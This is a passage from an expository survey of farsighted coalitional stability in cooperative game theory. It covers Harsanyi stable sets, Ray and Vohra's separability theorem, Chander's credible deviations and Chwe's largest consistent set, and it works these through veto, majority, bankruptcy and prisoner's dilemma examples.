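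When Harsanyi changed the definition of an objection, he kept the old convention that a moving coalition may name any payoffs for outsiders that complete an imputation. A Harsanyi stable set is a set of imputations that is internally and externally stable under these farsighted objections.

### A player who adds nothing

A four-player example from Ray and Vohra's survey shows what this can lead to. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can secure 2, and the three together can secure 6. A player alone can secure nothing. Player 4 adds nothing to any coalition, so all four together can also secure only 6. Every core outcome gives player 4 nothing, because the other three can secure the whole 6 without help. One core outcome is (2, 2, 2, 0), but this chain leads away from it:

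| Who moves | New division | Each mover's payoff before moving | Each mover's final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Player 2 | (0, 0, 0, 6) | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 4) | 0 | 1 |

Every mover gains by the end, and player 4 finishes with 4. Each move also satisfies the rule about what a coalition can secure, because player 4 and then player 2 take 0 for themselves, and players 1 and 2 take the 2 they can secure as a pair.

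Player 1 has no say when player 2 takes away the 6, and player 3 drops from 2 to 0 without moving. The final division, (1, 1, 0, 4), gives players 3 and 4 a total of 4, although together they can secure nothing once players 1 and 2 have left. Similar chains lead to this division from every other imputation, so it is a Harsanyi stable set by itself.

### Why Harsanyi stable sets are easy to find

Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games*, identified all the Harsanyi stable sets of games with transferable utility. (They call them farsighted stable sets.) Suppose each player alone can secure 0, and some coalition smaller than the whole group has a positive worth. A set of imputations is then a Harsanyi stable set exactly when it contains a single imputation x, and some coalition S smaller than the whole group satisfies two conditions:

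- xᵢ > 0 for every member i of S.
- The members' payoffs in x add up to no more than v(S).

To see why these conditions are enough, start from any other imputation z. Since x and z have the same total, some player j gets less at z than at x. Three moves then lead from z to x:

1. Player j moves alone and gives everything to some other member of S.
2. A member of S who now has nothing moves alone and gives everything to a player outside S.
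3. All the members of S now have nothing, and they move together to x.

These are the moves of the four-player example, with players 1 and 2 as S.

The conditions are also necessary. The total is the same in every imputation, so no move can make every player better off, and the last coalition to move must be smaller than the whole group. That coalition must be able to secure its members' payoffs at x, and since each member gains, each must end with more than 0.

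A set of several imputations cannot be stable. If it excludes an imputation, one of its members must dominate the excluded one. That member then meets the conditions and dominates the rest of the set too, which violates internal stability. If the set includes every imputation, one of them meets the conditions and dominates all the others, so internal stability fails again.

Existence is then easy to prove. One can take any smaller coalition with a positive worth, give each member a small positive amount and give the rest to the other players. This works even in Lucas's ten-player game, which has no stable set in the original sense. In that game, the five odd-numbered players can together secure 4 and all ten can secure 5, so Ray and Vohra can give each odd-numbered player 0.8 and each even-numbered player 0.2.

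The theorem also explains why no Harsanyi stable set contains a division in the interior of the core, where every smaller coalition gets more than its worth. A smaller coalition cannot make the last move to such a division because its worth is less than the division gives it, and the whole group cannot make that move either. Ray and Vohra illustrate this with the earlier three-player game, with all payoffs multiplied by six so that each pair can secure 3 and all three players together can secure 6. The equal division (2, 2, 2) is not a Harsanyi stable set, but (1, 1, 4) is, even though players 1 and 2 receive only 2 in total and could secure 3 together.

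Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, finds this last move odd because players 1 and 2 can determine everyone's payoffs, yet they settle for less than they could take, as if they wanted to help player 3. He also shows that if the core is empty, every imputation that gives each player more than they can secure alone is a Harsanyi stable set by itself, so together these sets exclude almost no imputations. In the majority game, for example, any division that gives something to at least two players is stable by itself.

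### Is naming outsiders' payoffs a legitimate tactic?

Béal and colleagues treat the power to set outsiders' payoffs as part of the players' strategy. In their example, a bankrupt firm leaves 7 to divide among four creditors, who claim 13, 9, 21 and 4. A coalition's worth is whatever remains after the creditors outside it are paid in full. The four creditors together can therefore secure 7, the first three can secure 3, and every other coalition nothing.

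The example starts from the Shapley value, a standard division based on each player's average contribution, which gives creditor 4 1 unit and the others 2 each. Creditor 4 proposes giving the entire 7 to creditor 3. Creditors 1 and 2 now have nothing, and they respond with a proposal that leaves creditor 3 with nothing too. The first three creditors then join forces and take 1 each, leaving creditor 4 with 4.

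The result is reasonable, since creditor 4 receives the full claim, but the way the bargaining reaches it is harder to defend. In this bargaining process, a proposal replaces the current division as soon as the proposing coalition accepts it, so the smallest creditor can eliminate what creditors 1 and 2 had without asking them. If the proposal were only a suggestion, they could ignore it and keep their 2 each.

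Bhattacharya and Brosi (2011), in *An Existence Result for Farsighted Stable Sets of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, extended the existence result to games without transferable utility. They require only that the payoff combinations giving each player at least what that player can get alone form a bounded set. The result covers the roommate example, in which the cycle ruled out any farsighted stable set.

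Ray and Vohra show how power over outsiders breaks that cycle. With the payoffs in the earlier table, suppose persons 2 and 3 share, so person 2 gets 2 and person 3 gets 1. Person 1 reduces person 2's payoff to 0. Persons 1 and 2 are then both willing to share, which gives person 1 a payoff of 2 and person 2 a payoff of 1. If person 1 could not change the others' payoffs, person 2 would still have 2 and would refuse to share with person 1 for only 1.

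### Coalitional sovereignty

Ray and Vohra's alternative replaces imputations with states, so a mover can no longer give outsiders more than they can secure. They also limit what a move can do. When a coalition T changes state x into state y, two conditions apply:

- *Untouched coalitions.* Any coalition in x that has no member in T still exists in y, with the same payoffs.
- *The moving coalition.* Any coalition T can form, stay together and choose any efficient division of what it can secure.

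Ray and Vohra call this requirement coalitional sovereignty. It covers only the immediate effect of a move, and other coalitions may still respond. In the four-player example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 form one coalition and receive 2 each, while player 4 is alone. Player 4 can no longer start the chain, because the first condition protects the other three players' payoffs.

Ray and Vohra need both the states and the limits on power. If they used states but let movers control outsiders' payoffs, every efficient division that gives each player a positive amount would be a stable set by itself. A player who wants such a division could leave and assign the worth of each remaining coalition to one of its members. The members with nothing would leave in turn until everyone was alone, and the whole group could then agree on that division.

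A move from one imputation to another cannot make everyone better off, because every imputation divides the whole group's worth. States also include situations where the group loses that worth, such as when everyone is alone, and from there everyone can gain at once. Chains of moves can therefore end in the interior of the core, even when movers must respect coalitional sovereignty. Sovereignty limits both the first coalition to move and those that respond, so it changes Harsanyi's solution completely instead of just adding or removing a few outcomes.

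The condition on untouched coalitions suits a characteristic function, which assumes that outsiders cannot change what a coalition can secure. It would need to be modified for the cartel of three firms, because an outside firm can affect what the cartel's members earn.

### The players left behind

The two conditions do not cover the members of a coalition that others have just left. If player 4 leaves a grand coalition with payoffs (2, 2, 2, 0), players 1, 2 and 3 are not an untouched coalition, so someone still has to specify whether they stay together and how they share what they can secure.

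Konishi and Ray (2003) let the remaining players regroup by a fixed rule that the mover cannot choose. Kóczy and Lauwers (2004), who studied myopic players, let the mover choose both the new groups and their payoffs.

For some of their results, Ray and Vohra assume that the remaining players stay together at first and receive a default payoff. A function f assigns them new payoffs based on what they had before the departure, and the mover has no influence over it. Their new payoffs must use everything they can now secure as a group. The function must also satisfy two requirements:

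- *Monotonicity.* The remaining players' payoffs all rise, all fall or all stay the same. If they fall, anyone who had a positive payoff keeps some of it.
- *Continuity.* A small change in the old payoffs produces only a small change in the new ones.

When player 4 leaves (2, 2, 2, 0), the other three can still secure the 6 they had between them. Their payoffs cannot all rise or all fall, so each keeps 2. In the three-player game with pairs worth 0.5, player 3's departure from the equal division reduces the other two players' total from 2/3 to 0.5. Both must lose something, so each might fall from 1/3 to 1/4, but player 3 cannot give the whole 0.5 to one and nothing to the other.

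The default function is an assumption about how people behave immediately after a departure, and the theory does not derive it from their bargaining. Ray and Vohra note that the function could also depend on who left, which they omit only for simplicity. Their theorem on stable sets with a single payoff division holds without a default function.

### Chander's credible deviations

Chander avoids the problem by returning to ordinary objections, where naming outsiders' payoffs does no harm. He keeps imputations but counts an objection only if it leads to what he calls a credible deviation.

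A deviation is an imputation that some coalition can move to, in which at least one coalition smaller than the whole group gets exactly its worth. The credible deviations form a stable set among the deviations, which means that no credible deviation has an ordinary objection leading to another credible deviation, and every deviation that isn't credible has an ordinary objection leading to one that is. An infinitely farsighted stable set consists of all imputations that have no ordinary objection leading to a credible deviation.

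Chander illustrates this with two firms whose smoke reduces the profits of a nearby laundry. The three can earn $40,000 together. As pairs, the two firms can earn $15,000, firm 1 and the laundry $31,000, and firm 2 and the laundry $36,000. The core is empty because satisfying every pair would take at least $41,000. Earlier writers had concluded that the three would never reach an agreement, because some pair could always do better.

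One agreement gives firm 1 $5,000, firm 2 $10,000 and the laundry $25,000. Firm 2 and the laundry could object by taking $10,500 and $25,500, which would leave firm 1 with $4,000. But firm 1 and the laundry could then take $5,000 and $26,000, leaving firm 2 with $9,000, less than it gets under the agreement. The first objection is therefore not credible, and the agreement belongs to an infinitely farsighted stable set.

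Every infinitely farsighted stable set contains the whole core, so Chander's approach restores the outcomes that Harsanyi's version excluded. In a convex game, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one within it, the core is the only such set. The four-player example is convex, so player 4 gets nothing. Chander proves that such sets exist in convex games and in three-player games where merging never reduces what coalitions can secure. He leaves open whether they generally exist in larger games with empty cores.

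Chander argues that his definition already includes foresight, because the test of credibility continues without end. But Harsanyi argued that a coalition may gain from a move that will not last, as players 2 and 4 do in Holzman's game. Chander's test excludes such moves because the outcomes they lead to are not credible. It therefore addresses inconsistency more than myopia. No core outcome can fail the test, even if some coalition would accept a temporary loss to reach something better.

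## What does the corrected farsighted stable set predict?

Chander recovered the core by giving up chains of moves, but Ray and Vohra's farsighted stable sets keep the chains and still recover nearly all of it. The central theorem of their 2015 article concerns farsighted stable sets that predict a single division, so each player's payoff is the same in every state in the set. Such a set is automatically internally stable, because nobody gains by moving between its states. External stability is demanding, because a farsighted objection must lead to that division from every state outside the set.

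### Separable divisions

A coalition can secure its share of a division if it can, on its own, give its members at least what the division gives them. With transferable utility, this means the members' payoffs in the division add up to no more than the coalition's worth.

An efficient division (Ray and Vohra say "allocation") is separable if, whenever non-overlapping coalitions can each secure their share and together leave out at least one player, some coalition among the players left out can secure its share too.

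In the earlier three-player game, where each pair can secure 3 and all three together can secure 6, the division (3, 3, 0) is not separable, because players 2 and 3 can secure their combined 3 as a pair but player 1 cannot get 3 alone. The equal division (2, 2, 2) is separable because the test applies only when some player or pair can secure its own share, and here none can.

Ray and Vohra prove that a division forms a single-payoff farsighted stable set exactly when it is separable. The set contains every state with those payoffs, and there may be several because different groupings of the players may produce the same division. The theorem needs only the two conditions of coalitional sovereignty.

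### Breaking up and regrouping

To prove that separability is enough, Ray and Vohra show how to get from any other state to the separable division, which is the target. The chain has two stages:

1. *Breaking up.* A player who would get more at the target, and who belongs to a coalition with others, leaves it to stand alone. This repeats as long as there is such a player. Every departure adds a coalition, so the departures must end. Unless the players have already reached the target, everyone who prefers it is now alone.
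2. *Regrouping.* The remaining players already get at least their target payoffs, so their coalitions can secure their shares. By separability, some coalition of the players who prefer the target can secure its share too, and it forms. The same argument then applies to those who are still waiting, until none are left. Everyone now has at least the target payoff, and nobody has more, because the target is efficient.

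If everyone prefers the target once the first stage is over, the players form the coalitions that produce it. Each mover has a lower payoff when it moves than it would have at the target, so the whole chain is a farsighted objection. Sovereignty protects the coalitions that regroup early from those that regroup later.

For example, suppose all three players are in one coalition with payoffs (1, 1, 4) and the target is (2, 2, 2). Player 1 leaves. Players 2 and 3 had 5 between them but can now secure only 3, so their payoffs might fall to 0.6 and 2.4. Player 2 then leaves, which leaves everyone with a payoff of zero, and all three agree on (2, 2, 2). Player 3 ends up with 2 less than at the start, but has to consent only at the last step, when the alternative is zero.

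The other half of the proof shows that a division that fails the test cannot be stable by itself. When a division fails, some coalitions can secure their shares of it, but no coalition of the remaining players can. Suppose those coalitions have formed and everyone else is alone. The coalitions' members have no reason to move toward the division, and sovereignty prevents the remaining players from taking their payoffs. The remaining players cannot get their own shares without the coalitions' members, so no farsighted objection leads to the division.

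This is why (1, 1, 4) fails. If players 1 and 2 have formed a pair and get 1.5 each, neither will move to an outcome that gives them 1, and player 3 can do nothing alone. In Harsanyi's version, player 3 could have started by reassigning the pair's payoffs.

When only one division is stable, every chain ends with the same payoffs ("all roads lead to Rome", as Ray and Vohra put it), so a coalition never has a better final outcome to hold out for.

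### How close is this to the core?

Every separable division is in the core. Suppose instead that a coalition T had an objection to one. T could then secure more than its share. By separability, some coalition of the other players could secure its share as well, then another coalition of those still left, and so on until every player belonged to one. Nobody would be worse off and the members of T would be better off, so the original division would not be efficient, as a separable division must be.

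In the other direction, every division in the interior of the core is separable, because no smaller coalition can secure its share. The two sets can therefore differ only at the boundary of the core, where some smaller coalition gets exactly its worth. The game with pairs worth 3 shows how the predictions compare:

| Division | In the core? | A farsighted stable set by itself? | A Harsanyi stable set by itself? |
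|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | Yes, in the interior | Yes | No |
| (1, 2, 3) | Yes, on the boundary | No | Yes |
| (3, 3, 0) | Yes, on the boundary | No | No |
| (1, 1, 4) | No | No | Yes |

In this game, a division is farsightedly stable by itself if every player gets less than 3. A division is a Harsanyi stable set by itself if every player gets something and at least one gets 3 or more. The two theories therefore have no prediction in common.

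Ray and Vohra also prove that, with a default function for the players left behind, this game has no other farsighted stable sets. Another such set could not include a division in the interior of the core, because that division would dominate everything else in the set. They show that the set would have to contain a state x in which all three players are together and each gets something. At least one player, say player 1, would get 3 or more in x.

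Players 2 and 3 would then get at most 3 between them at x, so they could do at least as well by forming a pair. They would not leave that pair to return to x. At least one of them, say player 2, would have to leave it for some other state in the set, z, and must get more at z than at x. Suppose player 1 also gets at least 3 at z. Player 2 can then leave x, so that player 1 has to share 3 with player 3 and gets less than 3. Player 1 leaves next, and all three agree on z. This is a farsighted objection from one member of the set to another, which internal stability forbids. The remaining cases lead to similar contradictions.

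The two versions sometimes agree. *A Theory of Stable Market Segmentations* (2022) examines how a market divides into segments and finds that the Harsanyi and Ray–Vohra sets coincide, each containing a single segmentation.

### Stability without an interior

Lucas's ten-player game, which has no classical stable set, shows why the boundary matters. Players 1 and 2 can secure 1 together, as can players 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10. All ten together can secure 5. Every core division must therefore give each pair exactly 1, so the core has no interior.

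Ray and Vohra give each odd-numbered player 0.9 and each even-numbered player 0.1. The only coalitions that can secure their shares are the five pairs and combinations of them. If some but not all of these pairs are set aside, the remaining players include another complete pair, which can also secure its share. The division is therefore separable, and a farsighted stable set exists.

The division that gives each odd-numbered player 0.8 and each even-numbered player 0.2 is also in the core, but it is not separable. The five odd-numbered players can secure their total of 4 without the others, but no coalition of even-numbered players can secure its share. Each of the two divisions is still a Harsanyi stable set by itself, because players 1 and 2 both get something and can secure their total of 1 as a pair.

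Competitive markets can also produce separable divisions. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Supplement to "Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set"*, consider people who start with various goods and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. The resulting payoffs are separable if people can always improve a bundle of goods by changing it slightly, and if people who find two different bundles equally good prefer a mixture of the two.

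Suppose a group could match its market payoffs using only the goods it started with. At market prices, a bundle as good as the one a person chose must cost at least that person's budget. The group's bundles add up to its original goods, so each must cost exactly its owner's budget. Each must also be the bundle its owner chose in the market, because otherwise an affordable mixture of the two would have been better. The group could therefore get its market bundles by trading only among its own members. The same is true of everyone else, so they can secure their shares too.

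The argument fails for goods that are useful only in combination, like left and right gloves. Suppose one person owns the only left glove and two people each own a right glove. Competition between those two drives the price of a right glove to zero, so the owner of the left glove gets everything. This payoff is in the core but is not separable.

### The veto game

This last economy produces the same game as the earlier market with one seller and two buyers. Player 1, the seller, can secure 1 with either or both of the others. Nobody can earn anything without player 1, who is therefore a veto player. The core is (1, 0, 0). Players 2 and 3 can secure their shares of zero, but player 1 cannot get 1 alone, so the game has no separable division and no single-payoff farsighted stable set.

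The game does have larger farsighted stable sets. For any number c strictly between 0 and 1, the set of all divisions that give player 1 exactly c and split the remaining 1 − c between players 2 and 3 in any way is a farsighted stable set. Ray and Vohra show that, with a default function, the game has no others.

To check external stability, start from a division outside the set. There are three cases:

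- If everyone has nothing, all three can move directly to a division in the set that gives each of them something.
- If player 1 gets less than c, player 1 leaves. That reduces everyone to nothing, and all three then agree on a division in the set.
- If player 1 gets more than c, players 2 and 3 withdraw together. Player 1 is now alone with nothing and agrees to take c, which leaves enough for both of the others to gain.

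To check internal stability, consider a move from one division in the set to another. Player 1 gains nothing, and players 2 and 3 cannot both gain. Suppose player 2 would gain and leaves a coalition of all three. Players 1 and 3 can still secure 1 together, so the default function makes neither of them worse off. Neither has a reason to continue the chain, because player 1 would end with c and player 3 with less than before.

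Every farsighted stable set must have this form. If two of its states gave player 1 different positive amounts, player 1 could leave the worse one, so that everyone gets nothing, and expect the others to agree to the better one. The set must also include every way to split the remainder, because a single player who wants a different split cannot get the others to follow.

With player 1 as the seller, the core predicts a price so high that neither buyer gains. The farsighted stable sets exclude that outcome, because the buyers can refuse to trade until the seller accepts less. But these sets do not determine how much less, since c can be any number between 0 and 1. In contrast, the classical stable set that treats the buyers alike fixes their relative payoffs but allows the seller any share from 0 to 1. Harsanyi's version predicts even less, because any division that gives something to player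 1 and to at least one other player is stable by itself.

### A small change in the veto game

The farsighted stable sets of the veto game disappear if all three players together can secure slightly more than 1. Suppose they can secure 1.1, while player 1 can still secure 1 with either partner. The core now has an interior, which consists of the divisions that give players 2 and 3 each more than 0 but less than 0.1. Each of these divisions is separable and forms a farsighted stable set by itself. Player 1 gets more than 0.9 in all of them.

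One of the old sets fixes player 1's payoff at 0.5 and lets the others split the remaining 0.6. It contains both (0.5, 0.55, 0.05) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.3). At the first division, player 3 can leave. Players 1 and 2, who had 1.05 between them, can then secure only 1, and both lose something. Player 1 now has less than 0.5 and leaves too, and then all three agree on the second division. This raises player 3's payoff from 0.05 to 0.3, so the set is not internally stable.

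Keeping only the divisions that give players 2 and 3 at least 0.1 each does not repair the set, because the smaller set is not externally stable. Suppose players 1 and 2 form a pair with 0.5 each and player 3 is alone. Every division in the smaller set gives player 1 exactly 0.5 and player 2 at most 0.5, so neither will move, and player 3 cannot change anything alone.

Adding the state with the pair does not help either. All three players would prefer a division such as (0.53, 0.53, 0.04), so internal stability would keep that division out of the set. There would then have to be a farsighted objection from that division back into the set. Suppose player 3's departure returns players 1 and 2 to 0.5 each. Player 3 gains nothing by leaving, so player 1 or player 2 must join the first move and end up better off. But that player could also break up the pair, leaving everyone with nothing, and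 reach the same final state. The state with the pair would then have a farsighted objection leading to another member of the set, which violates internal stability.

The example works with any increase above 1, however small, so an observer who knew each coalition's worth only approximately could not tell whether player 1 should expect nearly everything or some unspecified fraction. If player 1 could secure the original 1 by acting alone, (1, 0, 0) would be the only farsighted stable set.

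### Voting and other simple games

In a simple game, every coalition either wins and can secure 1, or loses and can secure nothing. The majority game and the veto game are both simple. The core of a simple game is often empty or, as in the veto game, contains no separable division, so we can learn little about simple games from the main theorem alone. Ray and Vohra therefore study them separately in their 2015 article.

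One of its theorems covers games in which the veto players can win by themselves, which Ray and Vohra call oligarchic. These games have single-payoff farsighted stable sets. Under the separability test, a division qualifies exactly when every veto player gets something and everyone else gets nothing. For example, if a project needs the consent of two partners and nobody else, any division that gives both partners a positive share forms a farsighted stable set by itself.

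In the majority game, the three equal splits between two players form both a classical and a farsighted stable set. The set remains externally stable because every ordinary objection is also a farsighted one. It is also internally stable. At (0.5, 0.5, 0), only player 3 would prefer another equal split, and if player 3 leaves, players 1 and 2 keep 0.5 each and have no reason to respond.

The same reasoning applies to every main simple solution, where each outcome gives fixed amounts to the members of one minimal winning coalition and nothing to everyone else. The winners already have the most that any outcome in the set could give them. The losers cannot disturb them, because the winning coalition needs no one else to win.

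Foresight can stabilize such a set that was not stable without it. Suppose there are five players, any four can win, and each outcome in the set gives 0.25 to each member of a winning coalition of four. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0), only players 4 and 5 would prefer an outcome in the set, and two players cannot win, so the set fails the classical test of external stability. But players 4 and 5 can withdraw together, which leaves everyone with nothing because the other three cannot win. Players 4 and 5 can then join two of the others, and all four receive 0.25.

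Many simple games also have what Ray and Vohra call discriminatory sets, in which some players get fixed positive amounts and the others split the rest in any way. The farsighted stable sets of the veto game have this form, with player 1 as the "discriminated" player, even though that player's fixed share may be as high as 0.99. Ray and Vohra also prove in the 2015 article that such sets exist when a group that can prevent everyone else from winning has replaceable members.

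Suppose player 4 can win with any one of players 1, 2 and 3, and those three can also win together. One farsighted stable set always gives 0.1 to player 4 and lets the others split the remaining 0.9. Two of them might want a different split, but they cannot force a new agreement by leaving, because the third can still win with player 4. The game also has a main simple solution that gives player 4 either 2/3 or nothing, depending on which coalition wins. The theory does not determine which of these sets to expect.

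Foresight makes no difference in pillage games, which Jordan introduced in 2006. In these games, a coalition can take what others have if it is more powerful than those who would lose, and wealth adds to power. Ray and Vohra assume that people who would lose only at the end of a chain of moves resist from the beginning. The first coalition to move must then be more powerful than all the eventual losers, so it could have moved directly to the final outcome. Farsighted and ordinary objections therefore lead to the same outcomes, and Harsanyi's criticism does not undermine the classical stable sets.

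Ray and Vohra took these results to suggest that single-payoff and multi-payoff farsighted stable sets do not coexist in the same game. This holds in the veto game, where the multi-payoff sets disappear once a separable division exists. But *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) shows that in matching markets, where each stable matching forms a farsighted stable set by itself, sets with several matchings can also exist.

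### Does a farsighted stable set always exist?

The roommate example has no farsighted stable set, but its payoffs are not transferable. In the version given earlier, each pair's payoffs add up to 3. If each pair could divide that 3 freely, the example would become the majority game with every payoff tripled, and the equal splits would form a farsighted stable set.

The history of the classical theory is a reason for caution here. Richard Stearns published an example without a classical stable set in 1964, but it also lacked transferable utility. Lucas's ten-player game later showed that a game may have no classical stable set even when coalitions can divide their worth freely. Ray and Vohra asked whether a similar counterexample exists for farsighted stable sets. In their 2013 draft they conjectured that every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set, and in 2015 they wrote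 that their results suggested this was true but that the question remained open.

Their theorems cover large classes of simple games, as well as games with a separable division, which include every game whose core has an interior. A game like Chander's, with two firms and a laundry, is not covered. It has an empty core and is not simple. Béal and colleagues' general existence result covers it, but only for Harsanyi stable sets.

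A more recent paper, *Existence of myopic-farsighted stable sets in matching markets* (accepted by *Econometrica* in January 2026), constructs stable sets for matching markets where some participants look ahead and others do not. Each farsighted participant receives the same payoff in every outcome in the set, while a myopic participant's payoff may vary. The theorem does not cover all games with transferable utility, so it does not settle Ray and Vohra's conjecture.

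## Should a coalition hope for the best or fear the worst?

A farsighted stable set excludes a state if at least one farsighted objection leads from it into the set. Other chains may begin with the same move and end badly for the coalition that made it, but they do not affect whether the state is excluded. Ray and Vohra therefore describe the first coalition to move as optimistic. This optimism is harmless when every outcome in the set has the same payoffs, but it can mislead the coalition when the players could end up at outcomes with different payoffs.

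We can see how by adding a fourth state, d, to the earlier three-state example. Player 1 can still move from state a, where each player gets 1, to state b, where each gets 0. From b, player 2 can now choose between state c, with payoffs (10, 10), and d, with payoffs (0, 20). Nobody can leave c or d.

The only farsighted stable set consists of c and d. It must contain both, because nobody can leave them, and it cannot contain b, because player 2 would leave b for either. It also excludes a, because player 1 can move from a to b, player 2 can then move to c, and each prefers c to the state they leave. But at b, player 2 will choose d, which gives them 20, over c, which gives them 10. Player 1 would then get 0 instead of the 1 they had at a, so a farsighted player 1 should stay at a.

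### Chwe's cautious alternative

In his 1994 paper formalizing farsighted objections, Chwe also proposed a solution for players who fear the worst. Under this solution, a coalition stays where it is if its move might lead to a stable state that does not benefit all its members.

Formally, a set K is consistent if it contains exactly the states x that pass the following test. For every coalition S and every state y to which S can move from x, K contains a state z with two properties:

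- *It could follow the move.* Either z is y itself, or y has a farsighted objection that leads to z.
- *It deters the move.* At least one member of S gets no more at z than at x.

A game may have several consistent sets, but one of them contains all the others. Chwe called it the largest consistent set.

In the four-state example, this set consists of a, c and d. State a belongs because player 1 can only move from there to b, and player 2 might then choose d, where player 1 gets less than at a. One such possibility is enough to keep a in the set. State b does not belong because player 2 can gain 10 by moving to c, where nothing further can happen.

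Caution gives the right answer here, but not if player 2's payoffs at c and d are swapped. Player 2 then prefers c, which gives player 1 a payoff of 10, so player 1 should leave a.

| Payoffs at c | Payoffs at d | Player 2's choice at b | What player 1 should do at a | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (0, 20) | d | Stay | c and d | a, c and d |
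| (10, 20) | (0, 10) | c | Leave | c and d | a, c and d |

Neither solution changes between the two cases, because both definitions depend only on whether player 2 would gain by leaving b, and player 2 would gain by moving to either state. Ray and Vohra conclude that assuming coalitions are always hopeful or always fearful is as arbitrary as assuming a fixed response by outsiders. Later theories add maximality, which requires that a moving coalition have no better move available.

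### Finding the set by elimination

If there are finitely many states, one can find the largest consistent set by repeated elimination:

1. Start with all the states.
2. Remove every state from which some coalition has a safe move. A move is safe if every remaining state that could follow it gives all the coalition's members more than they have now.
3. Repeat the second step with the states that remain, until no coalition has a safe move.

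Each removal takes away a possible deterrent, so a move that was risky in one round may be safe in the next. A consistent set never loses any of its states, because it contains a deterrent to every move away from them. The states left at the end also form a consistent set, which must be the largest because it contains all the others.

The largest consistent set also contains every farsighted stable set. If a coalition moves away from a state in a farsighted stable set, it could end up at a state in the same set where at least one of its members is no better off than before. This possibility deters the move, so the elimination never removes any of these states.

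The largest consistent set may contain much more than a farsighted stable set. In a coordination game from Xue, two players each choose between left and right and can change only their own choice. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 if their choices differ. When both have chosen left, player 1 can switch to right and expect player 2 to follow, so the only farsighted stable set is the outcome in which both choose right. The largest consistent set also includes the outcome in which both choose left.

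The largest consistent set also keeps the outcome in which both choose left. Player 1 does not switch to right because player 1 might then switch back and gain nothing, even though only player 1 could make that second move. Chwe did not expect the solution to pick out a single outcome. Its merit, in a phrase that Xue quotes, was "ruling out with confidence".

### Does anything always survive?

The largest consistent set is never empty when there are finitely many states. In the roommate example, which has no farsighted stable set, the largest consistent set contains all three arrangements, because any new pair might break up and leave one of its members with nothing.

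Chwe's original result also covered some infinite games, but only those whose states could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Nonemptiness of the largest consistent set* (Xue 1997) removed that restriction, so the result applies to an oligopoly in which firms may choose any quantity. The version in Xue's thesis requires only that there be no endless sequence of states in which each has farsighted objections leading to all the later ones. A finite game cannot have such a sequence, because some state would have to appear twice, and no state has a farsighted objection leading back to itself.

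Games with transferable utility usually violate this condition if a moving coalition may set outsiders' payoffs, as in Harsanyi's version. Many divisions then have farsighted objections leading to one another. Chwe found it difficult to prove that the largest consistent set is nonempty in games with more than three players, but Béal and colleagues proved it for every game with transferable utility. Each of these games has a Harsanyi stable set, which the largest consistent set must contain.

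Their bankruptcy example shows that the elimination can also be quite severe. Four creditors share 7, and the only smaller coalition that can secure anything is the first three, who can secure 3. Every farsighted objection must therefore end with a joint move by creditors 1, 2 and 3. That move gives each of them something and leaves creditor 4 with at least 4. Elimination takes three rounds:

1. The first round removes (0, 0, 0, 7). Creditors 1, 2 and 3 can move to (1, 1, 1, 4), and whatever follows, each of them will end up with something.
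2. The second round removes every other division that gives creditor 1, 2 or 3 nothing. That creditor can move alone to (0, 0, 0, 7). The players will not stop there, and any continuation gives the creditor something.
3. The third round removes every division that gives creditor 4 less than 4. Creditor 4 can move alone to (0, 0, 7, 0), which the second round removed, and any continuation gives creditor 4 at least 4.

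The remaining divisions give creditor 4 at least 4 and each of the others a positive amount. None of them can be eliminated, because each is a Harsanyi stable set by itself. The core gives creditor 4 at most 4, so it overlaps with these divisions only where creditor 4 gets exactly 4. This prediction, like the Harsanyi stable sets, depends on letting creditor 4 take away what the others have.

The result is sometimes less precise. Béal and colleagues identify a large class of games in which the largest consistent set contains every division that gives each player more than that player could get alone.

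### The prisoner's dilemma

*Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) compares the two solutions. In its main example, two players each get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can see each other's choices and respond to them.

If players can only act alone, both solutions consist of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who abandons mutual cooperation gets 5 only briefly, because the other player then defects too and both get 1. Mutual defection is also stable, because a player who starts cooperating gets 0, and the other player, who now gets 5, has no reason to start cooperating too.

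Suppose the players can also change their choices together, though neither has to stick to the new choice. Both solutions now consist of mutual cooperation alone. Finding the largest consistent set takes two rounds of elimination. The first removes the outcomes with a single defector, because the player who gets 0 can defect and will gain no matter what follows. The second removes mutual defection, because the players can safely move from there to mutual cooperation now that play can no longer end with only one of them defecting.

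The two solutions differ once the players can cooperate in degrees. To approximate a game with many alternatives, Suzuki and Muto let players 1 and 2 choose probabilities of cooperating, s₁ and s₂. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1 − s₁ + 4s₂, and player 2's is 1 − s₂ + 4s₁. A player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so an outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least 1.

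| Moves allowed | Farsighted stable sets | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|
| Individual only | Infinitely many, which together cover every individually rational outcome | Every individually rational outcome |
| Individual and joint | Single efficient outcomes, with two exceptions | Every individually rational outcome |

In the efficient outcomes, at least one player cooperates with certainty. Each of the two exceptions combines mutual defection with an efficient outcome that gives one player a payoff of only 1.

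When joint moves are possible, the largest consistent set still contains mutual defection because a player can respond by defecting partially. Suppose both players move from mutual defection to full cooperation. Player 1 could then lower s₁ from 1 to 1/4, raising player 1's payoff from 4 to 4.75 and reducing player 2's from 4 to 1. Player 2 already had 1 under mutual defection, so this possibility is enough to deter player 2 from the joint move. In the simpler game, player 1 could only defect completely, which would have left player 2 with 0, and player 2 would have responded.

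Suzuki and Muto conclude that the largest consistent set makes no useful prediction in a prisoner's dilemma with many alternatives. They compare some of their results to the folk theorem, which says that any individually rational payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the game is repeated forever. When players can move jointly, farsighted stable sets predict more, because they exclude nearly all inefficient outcomes. But there are infinitely many such sets, and the theory does not determine which efficient outcome the players will reach.

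### Greenberg's standards of behavior

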